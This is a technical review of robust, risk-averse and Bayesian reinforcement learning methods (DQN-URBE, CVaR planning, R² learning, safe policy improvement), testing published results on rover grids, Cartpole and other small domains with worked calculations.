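The proof also relies on a condition missing from the list of assumptions. It treats the worst transition from a state as independent of the values of the states that follow, but those values generally determine which transition is worst. This step is sound if the agent knows beforehand which outcome is worst. That is true on the rover grid as long as a crash is always worse than carrying on, but it may fail when the agent is unsure which of two neighbouring cells is more dangerous.

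The local uncertainty has an upper bound that depends only on how often the agent has tried the action:

ν(s, a) ≤ Q_max² × (number of possible next states) / (number of tries)

Q_max is the largest possible return, which the proof takes to be the episode length times the largest reward. If the rover has 200 steps and no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, Q_max is 200. With two possible outcomes per move, the bound is 80,000 divided by the number of tries, and the corresponding standard deviation falls to 0.1 only after eight million tries. In practice, the experimenters replaced the 80,000 with β², which is 0.25 for the rover because they used β = 0.5. O'Donoghue and colleagues used β = 0.01 for their Atari games after trying several values. The amount of exploration therefore depends on a setting that the experimenter picks with little guidance from the theorem.

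Derman and colleagues acknowledge that the deep version departs from the theory in other ways. The agent can revisit states, its policy keeps changing during training, and the network only approximates the solution. The uncertainty set also stays fixed, so an agent that sees few failures cannot become less pessimistic, although it can in the version for small problems.

DQN-URBE cannot count visits to every possible state, so it estimates the counts from the outputs of its neural network's last hidden layer. Each visit lowers the estimated uncertainty for that state and for similar ones, whatever the outcome. A move that succeeded in all of 1,000 attempts gets the same local uncertainty as one that failed in 500 of 1,000. This casts doubt on the claim that the bonus "detects changes in the level of adversity". A change in the environment can raise the estimate only indirectly, by leading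 the agent to unfamiliar states or by changing what the hidden layer computes.

### A sure 0.14 or a gamble

In the seven-state problem, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.14 and a gamble for a reward of 1, with odds that change three times. A fixed worst-case policy always takes the certain reward because the lowest chance of winning the gamble is zero.

| Phase | Chance of winning | Best choice | Best average | Always safe | Always gamble |
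|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | safe | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.8 | gamble | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.1 | safe | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.9 | gamble | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Average, if the phases are equally long | | | 0.495 | 0.14 | 0.450 |

An agent that is always cautious loses 0.66 per episode in phase 2 and 0.76 in phase 4, or 72% of the available return over the whole run. An agent that always gambles loses only 9%. Gambling at the wrong time reduces the return by at most 0.139 per episode because the bad state is worth 0 rather than a large negative amount. The problem therefore penalises caution much more than recklessness, so a high total reward is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

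Derman and colleagues plotted the accumulated reward of three agents, averaging the rewards of the two uncertainty-aware agents, URBE and UBE, over ten runs. The robust agent's reward grew steadily but slowly, and URBE did better than UBE. Derman and colleagues attribute the difference between URBE and UBE to UBE's failure to account for adversarial changes.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Both agents learn from all their past data, so old observations slow their response to a change. Suppose an agent has gambled 1,000 times in phase 2 and won 800 times. When the chance of winning drops to 0.1, its average estimate stays above 0.14 for another 16,500 gambles. A robust agent that subtracts a margin of 0.1 from the estimate stops gambling sooner, after 4,000.

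The margin has the opposite effect when conditions improve. After 100 losing gambles in phase 1, the ordinary estimate takes 22 gambles in phase 2 to rise above 0.14, and the robust estimate takes 43. The agent has to make those gambles while they still look worse than the sure reward, and the random disturbance helps it do so. The size of the margin in the experiment is not public, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

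The problem is a variant of one in *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lim, Xu and Mannor, 2013), which studies learning against an adversary. Their learner starts by assuming that every transition follows fixed probabilities. After each move, it compares the value it expected with the value of the state it reached. If the total shortfall for an action exceeds what chance can plausibly explain, the learner treats that action as adversarial from then on.

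In an example from Lim and colleagues, a safe action yields 0.18 per step, and a risky one yields 0.25 until conditions change and then 0.01. After a long stretch at 0.01, an ordinary learner could still estimate the risky action at 0.19, because it treated two uncertain states as independent when they had changed together. In their simulations, the ordinary learner earned less than the policy with the best worst-case return, while their method earned more. Their method adjusts to unexpected observations, whereas the count-based estimate in DQN-URBE does not. Lim and colleagues' method would have been a useful fifth agent, at least on the seven-state problem, though it does not scale to large domains.

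### The rover results

For the rover, Derman and colleagues trained each agent for up to 3,000 episodes at p = 0.005 and tested it for 200 episodes. They built the uncertainty set by drawing 15 failure probabilities between 0 and 1. The networks used two hidden layers of ten units each for the values and one hidden layer of 15 units for the uncertainty.

| Agent | At p = 0.005 | As p rises |
|---|---|---|
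| DQN | Does well | Falls steeply |
| DQN-UBE | Does well | Falls steeply, and below robust DQN above p = 0.2 |
| Robust DQN | Never reaches the goal | Stays level, with no failures |
| DQN-URBE | Does well | Falls less steeply |

In the visit maps for p = 0.005, DQN-URBE spent a large share of its visits at the goal, while robust DQN never reached it. The maps for p = 0.2 compare DQN-URBE with DQN-UBE, and Derman and colleagues judge DQN-URBE more robust because it still reached the goal. They did not publish a map of robust DQN at p = 0.2, where it never failed because it did not move.

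The uncertainty set alone can explain why robust DQN never reached the goal, because only the largest failure probability in the set matters. If the 15 values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the largest will be 15/16 on average, or about 0.94, which is nearly 190 times the training value. With that failure probability, a rover has about a 2 in 10²² chance of crossing from corner to corner.

Even the last step is not worthwhile for the robust rover. With rewards of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing, moving to the goal from the neighbouring cell has a worst-case expected value of 0.06 − 0.94 = −0.88. If waiting has no penalty, the goal reward must be more than 15 times the failure penalty for the step to be worthwhile. If the reward and penalty are the same size, the step is worthwhile when the largest value in the list is below 0.5, but 15 uniform draws produce such a list only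 once in about 33,000 attempts.

Robust DQN was right to stay put, given that its uncertainty set included near-certain failure. A comparison with a robust DQN whose set stopped at a low failure probability, such as 0.03, would have been a fairer test of whether DQN-URBE improves on robust planning.

DQN-URBE used the same kind of list, which makes its success at p = 0.005 hard to explain. Once it has learned the robust values and its uncertainty is negligible, it chooses actions by the same rule as robust DQN, so it should also stay in its corner. Since it reached the goal, either the random disturbance was still large enough to override the robust values, or the network had not learned those values accurately. In either case, it avoided conservatism because its training was incomplete, and a longer run might have made it more conservative.

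### Reaching the goal at p = 0.2

Under the failure rule with p = 0.2, any rover has at most a 1.8% chance of crossing from corner to corner. Some rovers started closer to the goal, but the average chance of reaching it would be at most 4.9% even if the starting zone covered a quarter of the grid.

We would therefore expect about two arrivals in 100 episodes from the corner and no more than about five from the larger zone. Even if every episode starts in the corner, the chance of at least one arrival is 84%. The statement that DQN-URBE reached the goal at p = 0.2 is compatible with the rule if it means that the rover arrived in a few episodes. But a rover that always heads for the goal still fails in at least 95% of episodes. Two such rovers have the same chance of arriving, so a difference in arrivals between DQN-URBE and DQN-UBE would come from luck or from one of them going off course.

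The rule also limits how well a frozen policy can do at both ends of the test range. Suppose a rover starts in the corner and reaches the goal in 80% of episodes at p = 0.005. About 9% of complete trips fail at that value, so the rover must attempt the crossing in at least 88% of episodes. At p = 0.2, it then fails in at least 86% of episodes. It cannot keep most of its success in the training environment and also avoid most failures in the harder one, because it cannot tell which environment it is in until a move fails.

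An agent that chose at random between DQN and robust DQN before each episode would produce a curve between theirs. With equal odds, it would earn about half of DQN's reward advantage at p = 0.005 and suffer about half of DQN's failures at p = 0.2. To show that DQN-URBE offers a better trade-off than random choice, its curve would have to lie above that of every such mixture, and this grid allows only a very small margin.

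If DQN-URBE did much better than these limits allow, the program must have used a different failure rule from the published one. For example, if only downward moves could fail, a corner-to-corner trip would have nine risky moves instead of 18, and the best chance of arriving at p = 0.2 would be 13%. The published maps do not settle the question because they use only four colours, but a count of arrivals, failures and timeouts for each agent would settle it.

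Besides these counts and the numerical rewards, Derman and colleagues leave out several details that affect the interpretation:

- the 15 probabilities themselves and the distribution they came from
- the number of training runs behind the rover and Cartpole curves, and how much the runs differed
- whether the random disturbance stayed on during testing
- how the failure penalty entered the robust target, since their equation has the reward depend on the action and not on its outcome

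DQN-UBE fell below robust DQN at about p = 0.2, which gives a hint about the missing rewards. If the plot shows undiscounted totals, the rovers start in the corner, and robust DQN uses all 200 steps, then the failure penalty must be roughly 200 times the step penalty, plus 2% of the goal reward. A rover that always crashes would then score almost the same as one that safely waits out the whole episode without moving towards the goal.

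### Is the uncertainty bonus caution or optimism?

In *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) train an agent to maximise the average value plus λ times the standard deviation, which estimates the agent's uncertainty. They use a positive λ when the agent can gather new data, which makes it optimistic, so it explores actions it knows little about. When the agent has to learn from a fixed data set and cannot correct its mistakes, they use a negative λ so that it avoids those actions.

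DQN-URBE in effect draws a new λ for each action at every step, and λ is negative half the time. The resulting term, which Derman and colleagues call a bonus, adds nothing to an action's value on average. The table shows how often the agent would choose an action with an uncertain value over a sure 0.14.

| Estimated value of the uncertain action | Standard deviation 0.01 | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.3 |
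|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 18% | 38% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 95% | 70% |

As uncertainty grows, both rates move towards 50%, so an action that looks bad gets chosen more often and one that looks good gets chosen less often. The rule never makes the agent avoid an action because its value is uncertain. An agent with λ = −1 would always reject an action with an estimated value of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.3, since 0.30 − 0.3 is less than 0.14, whereas DQN-URBE would take it 70% of the time.

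The caution in DQN-URBE therefore comes entirely from the robust values, and the uncertainty term counteracts it whenever staying put has the highest robust value. This may be reasonable during training, when the agent can only learn how dangerous a move is by trying it. The method does not limit the number of failures during training, although Derman and colleagues describe it as safe exploration. On the rover grid, a training failure results in a penalty and a restart, but a real vehicle would need a separate limit on failures.

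These agents also measure a different kind of uncertainty from the one the test examines. A rover that makes 50,000 moves towards the goal at p = 0.005 can estimate p with a standard error of about 0.0003. By then it has practically no epistemic uncertainty about its training environment and has strong evidence against p = 0.2. The experimenter then changes p to 0.2. More training data cannot protect the rover against this change, because the data describe a different environment.

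The same limit applies to newer Bayesian methods. In *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent updates its beliefs during training and accounts for the remaining uncertainty. Its beliefs converge to the true transition probabilities of the training environment, and its policy becomes nearly optimal there. The part of its caution that comes from scarce data fades as it learns. To guard against a later change in the environment, an agent needs a set of alternative transition probabilities that does not shrink as data accumulate, and someone has to choose its size.

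Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use separate rules for exploration and protection. During training, their agent picks the policy with the best worst-case performance under the most favourable model that fits the data. A simulated adversary then picks disturbances under the least favourable model. When training ends, the algorithm returns the policy with the best pessimistic estimate among those it has tried, so the agent can explore boldly while it learns without doing so in use.

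Curi and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum that the agent has to swing upright. Some robust agents never learned the swing, and an ordinary exploring agent learned it but got much worse as the disturbances grew. The agent with separate rules learned it and coped better with the disturbances. Curi and colleagues attribute the robust agents' failure to a lack of exploration, which might also have contributed to robust DQN's failure on the rover grid. This is easy to check on the grid, because a computer can solve the robust problem exactly for 100 cells. If the exact solution stays in the corner, more exploration would not have helped.

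### Cartpole

On Cartpole, the agents trained with a pole length of 0.75 for up to 4,000 episodes of at most 200 steps each. The uncertainty set consisted of 15 lengths drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0.75. Unlike the rover, the Cartpole agent has no safe action that avoids the task. A conservative policy here handles several pole lengths but performs worse at the training length.

Robust DQN scored poorly at the training length, but its score changed little as the length varied. DQN-UBE was the most sensitive to changes in length. DQN-URBE scored best at the training length and at longer ones.

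DQN-URBE's lead at the training length is surprising, because an ordinary DQN is trained to maximise its return at exactly that length, and a robust method should at best match it if both are fully trained. Discounting could account for some of the difference, since the agents train with γ = 0.9 but are scored on the number of steps. More likely, the lead reflects better exploration or a lucky training run. In that case, DQN-URBE's advantage at longer pole lengths may also come from better training rather than from planning for the worst case.

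Derman and colleagues looked for evidence of exploration by plotting the cart positions and pole angles that two of the agents reached in 200 test episodes. Robust DQN covered a narrower range than DQN-URBE, and the researchers suggest this may explain Robust DQN's conservative behaviour. But a narrow range could also result from good control, because a controller that balances the pole perfectly keeps it nearly vertical and hardly moves the cart. The range during training would be a better measure of exploration than the range during testing.

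DQN-URBE converged more slowly than robust DQN at first, but only DQN-URBE recovered when the pole length changed from 0.75 to 1.25 during training. The plot leaves out DQN and DQN-UBE, so it does not show whether a non-robust agent with the same exploration rule would have recovered just as well.

It is also unclear whether the new length was inside the uncertainty set. The largest of 15 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, so the sampled lengths would typically reach 1.25 only if the standard deviation was at least 0.29. If it was smaller, both agents were planning for the wrong range of pole lengths after the change. DQN-URBE's recovery would then show that exploration can make up for a bad uncertainty set, a more interesting result than faster learning within a good one.

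### Later work on the two equations

No one seems to have published a replication of the rover comparison, and later researchers have used the original UBE more than URBE. *STEERING* (2023), which is about efficient exploration, includes UBE but not URBE among its five comparison methods, and describes UBE's ban on revisiting states as a strong assumption.

Luis and colleagues examined how loose the original type of bound is and showed that it includes some ordinary randomness as lack of knowledge. In a small example, the bound was 21.3, about 36% above the true variance of 15.7. The excess disappears if both the environment and the policy are deterministic. They replaced the bound with an equation that gives the exact variance, again assuming that the agent never revisits a state.

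They also tested their method on a grid of seven connected rooms, where a move goes in a random direction 5% of the time. This grid violates the condition, but their agent still found good policies with less total loss than the alternatives over 5,000 episodes. Overestimating the uncertainty only wastes time in those rooms, because no move ends the episode. On the rover grid, it leads the agent to make more moves that can destroy it. Nobody appears to have measured how loose the URBE bound is in such a setting.

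Newer work uses the agent's beliefs about the model to handle the trade-off between exploration and protection. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives algorithms for agents that learn while acting in the real environment, with proven limits on how much return they lose while learning. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) addresses the same trade-off.

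## Risk-averse, regularised and Bayesian planners on small domains

On the 2019 rover grid, robust DQN never moved because its uncertainty set included near-certain failure on every move. Researchers have looked for less conservative ways to protect against a wrong model, for example by limiting how much can go wrong in total or by weighting the possible models by how likely they are. Most tests use grids or games small enough to check the main effects by hand.

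### A total budget for things going wrong

For a random cost Z, Chow and colleagues define the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of cases, as

CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of { w + E[max(Z − w, 0)] / α }

The best w is the cost at which the worst fraction α of outcomes begins, and the second term adds the average excess over w among those outcomes. CVaR equals the expected cost at α = 1 and approaches the highest possible cost as α approaches 0.

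Chow and colleagues proved in 2015 that minimising CVaR also guards against model error. Suppose an adversary can multiply each transition probability by some factor, as long as the probabilities out of each state still add up to one and the product of the factors along any path does not exceed a budget η. The highest expected cost the adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the original cost at α = 1/η.

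In the corridor with p = 0.1, a budget of 5 lets nature raise p to 0.5, which is why the average over the worst fifth of runs matched the expected value at p = 0.5. An agent that uses CVaR goes on if α is above 0.26. This threshold corresponds to a budget of 3.9, which lets nature raise p to 0.39, the break-even value found earlier.

The proof multiplies the factors along each path to get a single weight between 0 and η. Nature maximises the harm by giving the weight η to the worst paths until no probability is left, so the result is the average over the worst 1/η of cases. Strictly, this requires nature to react to the whole path so far, but the paper's notation lets each factor depend only on the time and the two states involved.

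Chow and colleagues call this much less conservative than a rectangular set, in which nature can apply its worst factor at every step. Whether that is true depends on the failure rule. The table shows both kinds of adversary on the 18-move trips from the earlier comparison of failure rules.

| Situation | Failure under the nominal model | Worst case, total budget of 9 | Worst case, factor of 9 on every move |
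|---|---|---|---|
| Direct failure, p = 0.005 | 9% | 78% | 56% |
| Random slips, rocks directly alongside | 20% | 100% | 88% |
| Random slips, one free cell before the rocks | 0.3% | about 3% | about 20% |

If a crash takes two slips, the rectangular adversary can apply its factor twice, so the budget makes a large difference. If one failed move ends the episode, the budgeted adversary is more pessimistic than the rectangular one, because it can raise the failure probability of later moves by a factor of more than nine to make up for the runs that have already ended. A CVaR planner should therefore strongly favour a one-cell margin on a map with rocks, but on the 2019 grid it would be even less likely to set out.

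### Moved obstacles on the 2015 terrain map

Chow and colleagues planned two policies on the original terrain map, a risk-neutral one (α = 1) and a risk-averse one (α = 0.11, a budget of about 9). They then made 20 altered maps, in which each obstacle had a 50% chance of moving one cell in a random direction, and ran each policy 20 times on each map.

| Policy | Failures in 400 runs | Average cost of successful runs | Approximate moves |
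|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | over 120 | 18.137 | 46 |
| Risk-averse | 5 | 18.878 | 56 |

The start and goal are 48 moves apart and each move costs 1, so these averages must be discounted costs. At γ = 0.95, a trip of n moves has a discounted cost of (1 − 0.95^n)/0.05, and solving for n gives the last column. The conversion is approximate. A 46-move trip is impossible, so the program probably counted the first or last moves differently. Averaging discounted costs also understates the average length when trips vary in length, because each extra move adds less to the discounted cost than the one before.

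Discounting thus hides most of the detour, as noted earlier. Even a trip of 100 moves would have cost only 19.9.

The risk-averse policy's extra cost was justified on these maps. A crash halfway along the route has a total discounted cost of about 26, including the crash penalty, which is 40 before discounting. The risk-averse policy therefore has the lower average cost if it prevents a crash in more than about one run in ten, and it did so in nearly three in ten.

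The 400 runs are not independent, because an obstacle that lands on the route can make all 20 runs on that map fail. Six blocked maps could account for 120 failures. The failure rates are therefore less certain than they would be with 400 independent runs, but the gap between the policies is still far too large to dismiss.

The theorem doesn't cover this test either, because nature can only multiply probabilities and so cannot produce a crash in a cell that the nominal map shows as empty. The risk-averse policy succeeded because it already kept away from the obstacles to avoid slipping into them, and that margin also helps when an obstacle is one cell out of place. It might have failed if the shift had been five cells.

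To find the policies, Chow and colleagues added the current level α to the state. The level rises after a bad outcome because nature has less budget left, so the agent becomes less cautious, whereas a good outcome makes the agent more cautious. With 21 levels for each of the 3,312 states, planning took about two hours. The update rule is exact for a fixed policy. To prove that it also finds the best policy, they swap the order of a minimum over policies and a maximum over nature's choices. This swap is not always valid, so a better risk-averse policy may exist.

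### Replacing the worst-case search with a penalty

Robust Q-learning has to search for the worst model at every update. Twice-regularised (R²) learning, a 2023 method by Derman and colleagues, replaces this search with a formula. Regularisation means adding a penalty to the quantity an algorithm optimises.

Suppose the uncertainty set for each state and action contains every list of transition probabilities within a Euclidean distance c of the nominal list. The most damaging change points directly away from the list of state values v, and it lowers the expected next value by c‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. If the reward is also uncertain by up to b, the learning target becomes

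r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − b − γc‖v‖

The formula is this simple because the uncertainty set includes impossible models, with probabilities that are negative or don't add up to one. "Twice" refers to a second penalty, on the policy, which applies when the uncertainty is independent only between states. This second penalty is smallest when the agent randomises. With four actions, choosing evenly among them halves the whole penalty.

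Derman and colleagues compared three versions of Q-learning on their 10 by 10 rover grid, with b and c both set to 0.01. All three learned the task in a similar number of steps, but their computing times differed greatly.

| Method | Time per update | Time to converge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2 microseconds | under 4 seconds |
| R² | about 8 microseconds | under 4 seconds |
| Robust | about 30 milliseconds | over 2 minutes |

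R² updates were about 4,000 times as fast as robust Q-learning updates, partly because robust Q-learning used a general-purpose optimiser. For sets with an upper and lower limit on each probability, the procedure described earlier, which assigns as much probability as allowed to the worst outcomes first, needs little more than a sort. With neural networks, the R² update was about nine times as fast as the robust one.

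After training without slips, the R² and robust policies handled more frequent slips about equally well, and both were less sensitive to them than the ordinary policy was. Derman and colleagues show this in a graph but don't give the numbers.

The formula does not explain this advantage. When b and c are the same everywhere, it subtracts the same amount from every action in every state, which is equivalent to a larger penalty per step. On a grid without slips, the best policy is then the same as the ordinary agent's, unless the penalty is so large that crashing gives a higher return. The formula therefore gives the R² rover no extra incentive to keep away from rocks once training is complete.

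The difference may come from exploration. If all Q-values start at zero, a larger step penalty makes tried actions look worse than untried ones. The R² agent would then visit more of the grid and learn better actions for the states it reaches when it slips off its route. Running ordinary Q-learning with the same extra step penalty would test this explanation.

The proof that R² learning yields an optimal policy requires c to be no larger than the smallest transition probability in the nominal model. On a grid, that probability is zero because an agent cannot jump to distant cells, so the proof does not apply for any positive c.

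### Tiles with unknown behaviour

A Bayesian planner gives each possible model a probability and updates these beliefs as it gathers data. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, add a parameter β that sets the agent's attitude to what it does not know. The agent values an uncertain action at

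(1/β) ln E[ exp(β × expected return under the model) ]

where E averages over its beliefs about the model. In the limit β = 0 this is the ordinary Bayesian average. Negative values give more weight to bad models and positive values to good ones. Suppose the corridor agent thinks that p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and recall that stopping is worth 2.

| β | Value of going on | Choice |
|---|---|---|
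| Very large | 7.2 | go on |
| 0 | 3.6 | go on |
| −0.1 | 2.9 | go on |
| −0.26 | 2.0 | either |
| −1 | 0.6 | stop |
| Very large and negative | 0 | stop |

One formula thus covers the range from the best case to the worst. URBE adds random noise that is as likely to favour an uncertain action as to penalise it, whereas β always pushes in the same direction. β depends on the scale of the rewards, so if every reward is multiplied by ten, β must be divided by ten to keep the same behaviour.

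The test grid has holes, walls and "chance tiles", which push the agent to a neighbouring tile with probabilities unknown to the agent. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other step. Reaching the goal or a hole sends the agent back to the start, and γ is 0.9. With rewards this small, the β values of 400 and −400 that Grau-Moya and colleagues used come close to pure optimism and pure worst-case planning.

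Grau-Moya and colleagues tested an optimistic agent, which took a route across chance tiles at the bottom of the map, and a pessimistic agent, which avoided the tiles by taking a route at the top. They ran both in a friendly environment and an unfriendly one, where each chance tile pushed the agent in a fixed direction 99.9% of the time. A pessimistic agent that stays off the tiles does equally well in both environments, but it misses the shortcut it could have taken in the friendly one.

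Another parameter, precision, controls how reliably the agent picks its best action. Agents with low precision preferred broad corridors to narrow ones because their own random choices could take them into a hole. Agents with high precision used the narrow corridors, which were shorter. An agent's own errors therefore affect its route much as slippery ground does.

In a second experiment, the agent updated its beliefs each time it entered a chance tile, over 300 steps. More optimistic agents visited the tiles more often and collected more data, but at first they tended to persist with bad routes. The experiment used only positive values of β. A strongly pessimistic agent would never enter the tiles, so it would never learn whether they are safe.

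### When the prior is wrong

A Bayesian planner can also start with a bad prior. *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Sharma, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) guards against this by applying CVaR to the agent's expected returns across the candidate models. An adversary shifts the prior towards the models where the agent's expected return is lowest, but it can raise a model's probability to at most 1/α times the original.

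If the two corridor models are equally likely, this agent goes on when α is above 0.69. An agent with the same beliefs that applies CVaR to individual outcomes, as in the 2015 method, needs α above 0.77, because it also guards against chance within each model. The difference is larger when the model is known. If p is known to be 0.1, the agent of Sharma and colleagues goes on at any α, because it guards only against uncertainty about the model.

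The planner treats the problem as a repeated game. The agent improves its plan against the average of the adversary's past choices, and the adversary chooses the permitted prior under which the agent's average plan does worst. The adversary's latest choice may keep switching between models, but the averages converge. The agent's plan can depend on everything it has seen, so it can take an early action just to find out which model is true.

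Sharma and colleagues tested this on a simulated patient with 20 levels of health, where level 0 is death. The patient starts at level 3. The planner looks four steps ahead and chooses among three treatments. The patient may respond to these treatments in any of 15 patterns. The prior gives the first pattern a probability of 0.25 and each of the others about 0.054.

The plan with α = 1 did best when the prior was accurate, but its results fell quickly when the true mix of patients was worse. With α = 0.2, results varied much less but were lower under the accurate prior. An intermediate value of 0.6 gave some protection with what Sharma and colleagues call a small loss in performance. They plot these differences as curves.

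A setting of 0.2 does not protect against every individual pattern. The adversary can raise the probability of a rare pattern from 0.054 to only 0.27, so it has to spread its weight over at least four rare patterns unless it uses the common one. An individual patient has just one pattern, and if it is the worst of the rare ones, the plan can do worse than its guaranteed average.

The opposite happens in the other test, a game with two possible models that have prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. When α is 0.4 or less, the adversary can put all its weight on either model, so planning is fully worst-case and lowering α further has no effect. The meaning of α therefore depends on how finely the designer divides the possibilities into models.

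### Improving on an existing policy

A company or hospital often has a policy in use and limited data about alternatives. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, call a new policy safe if it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the existing one, the baseline. They look for the policy π with the largest guaranteed improvement:

max over π of min over P in U of [ return of π under P − return of the baseline under P ]

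Both returns are calculated under the same model P. A simpler test accepts a new policy only if its worst-case return beats the baseline's best-case return. In an example by Petrik and colleagues, a new policy earns 11 under one model and −9 under another, while the baseline earns 10 and −10. The new policy is better by 1 under both models, but the simpler test rejects it because −9 is less than 10.

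The best policy may be randomised. Suppose one action improves on the baseline by 1 under the first model and by 0 under the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected gain of 0.5 under either model.

This definition of safety depends entirely on the baseline, so a "safe" policy can be as dangerous as a dangerous baseline. If p could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 in the corridor, an agent whose baseline is to go on keeps going, because stopping would be 5.2 worse if p is 0.1. An agent whose baseline is to stop keeps stopping, because going on would be 2 worse if p is 0.5.

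Finding the best policy is NP-hard even for rectangular sets. Petrik and colleagues therefore use an approximation that treats the estimated transitions of the baseline's own actions as exact, which turns the problem into an ordinary robust one. They argue that these transitions are well known because the data usually come from running the baseline. The safety guarantee does not hold where those estimates are poor.

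They tested the approximation on a grid with 12 columns and 3 rows that represents customers of a website. The columns are stages of a visit, and the rows are customer characteristics such as satisfaction. The reward depends only on the column:

−1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3, 3, 4, 5

The best columns are at the far end, beyond three columns with negative rewards. A move left or right fails with probability 0.9, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the row, and a failed move puts the customer in a random column. The baseline is the best policy for a model that ignores the rows.

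With few samples, a planner that trusted the estimated model could do much worse than the baseline. The approximate method avoided this, and when the model error was large, it improved on the baseline more than the other methods did. These results are averages over 40 runs. The data came from a policy that chose actions at random, so the method did well without the plentiful baseline data meant to justify its main assumption.

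Full robustness requires a lot of data here. With 36 cells and four actions, the error bound that Petrik and colleagues derive for 95% confidence limits the shift in probability to 0.1 only after about 1,650 tries of an action in a cell. Covering the whole grid this way takes about 237,000 tries. Until then, a robust planner has to consider very bad models, and the simpler test will often leave the baseline in place.

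### Planning only for the current state

The planners described so far compute a policy for every state in advance. An online planner instead simulates possible futures from the current state, picks one action, and plans again after the move. Shazman and colleagues made a robust online planner and tested it on Frozen Lake in the experiment described earlier.

For each action, the planner samples C possible next states from its model and estimates their values by looking further ahead. An ordinary planner averages these values. The robust planner plans for the worst case in which a total probability ρ moves to a fail state worth nothing, so it effectively replaces the best fraction ρ of the sampled values with zeros before averaging. If seven of ten samples have a value of 1 and three have a value of 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.85, while the robust value at ρ = 0.2 is (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5)/10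 = 0.65. This takes hardly any extra computation and amounts to applying CVaR at every step and then scaling down the result.

Shazman and colleagues prove that the policy can come as close to the best worst-case return as the user wants, with computation that does not depend on the number of states. However, the guarantee requires far too many samples to be practical. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, getting within a tenth of the largest possible return takes a tree 11 steps deep and about 65 million samples per action at every node, or more than 10^92 samples in all. The Frozen Lake planner looked three steps ahead, so its results support the method but not the guarantee.

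*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more simulations on promising actions. The planner estimates the rewards and transitions at each node, then uses the worst values within a chosen distance of those estimates. The error at the root shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n visits, as in ordinary tree search. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues report that the planner handled a mismatch between the planning model and the real one better than ordinary tree search did on Frozen Lake and the Gambler's Problem.

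In the Gambler's Problem, a gambler bets on repeated tosses of a biased coin and stops when their capital reaches 0 or 100. The only unknown is the chance of winning a toss, so the problem isolates the effect of getting that probability wrong. The table gives the probability of reaching 100 from a capital of 50.

| Strategy | Win chance 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 each time | almost 0% | 12% | 88% | almost 100% |
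| Bet everything at once | 40% | 49% | 51% | 60% |

Small bets are best when the odds favour the gambler; otherwise it is best to bet everything. A planner set to a win chance of 0.51 when the true chance is 0.49 will choose small bets and succeed 12% of the time, compared with 49% if it bet everything. A robust planner that allows for a win chance of 0.4 will bet everything. If the true chance is 0.6, its success rate will be 40 percentage points lower than with small bets.

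The shape of the uncertainty set also matters here. Suppose the nominal win chance is 0.6, and nature can move a probability of 0.1 to any outcome. Nature can then ruin the gambler on one toss in ten, however small the bet. A gambler making small bets needs at least 50 tosses to reach 100, and so succeeds at most 0.5% of the time in the worst case. The robust planner therefore bets everything, even though no real coin toss could lose the gambler more than the amount bet.

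### Ties between worst-case policies

If the win chance lies between 0.5 and 0.6, the worst case is 0.5, a fair coin. Every strategy that plays until the end then reaches 100 from 50 exactly half the time, so a robust planner ranks them all equally. It may bet everything, although small bets would be no worse at 0.5 and would almost always succeed at 0.6.

Abate and colleagues designed best-effort policies for such cases, meaning policies that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the uncertainty set and better under at least one. Abate and colleagues prove that, for the usual rectangular sets, at least one policy is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case.

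The method first finds all the policies that are optimal in the worst case, then keeps those with the highest return under the most favourable model. If only one policy remains, it is best-effort. If several remain, the method compares how quickly their returns change as the model moves between the two extremes.

A two-state example shows how much value a robust planner can lose. One action leads to the rewarding state with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. Both are worthless in the worst case, ξ = 0, so a robust planner may pick either. At ξ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, always choosing the second action is worth 6.2, compared with 4.5 for always choosing the first.

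Abate and colleagues ran PRISM, a standard program for analysing such models, on the slippery grid. In each pair of actions on this grid, one has a fixed slip probability and the other may slip less. PRISM's choice depended mainly on the order in which they listed the actions. On a 100-cell grid, it chose the better action in 22% of cells when that action was listed second and in 90% when it was listed first. A second pass for the most favourable model raised both figures to 100%. This pass doubled the running time on 100 cells, from about 2 to 4 seconds, but added only about 11% on 10,000 cells.

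Abate and colleagues report the share of best-effort actions but not the returns. The gain in returns could be substantial. If the worst-case slip probability is 0.25 and the true one is 0.05, an 18-step route takes about 19 attempts with best-effort actions and 24 with the others.

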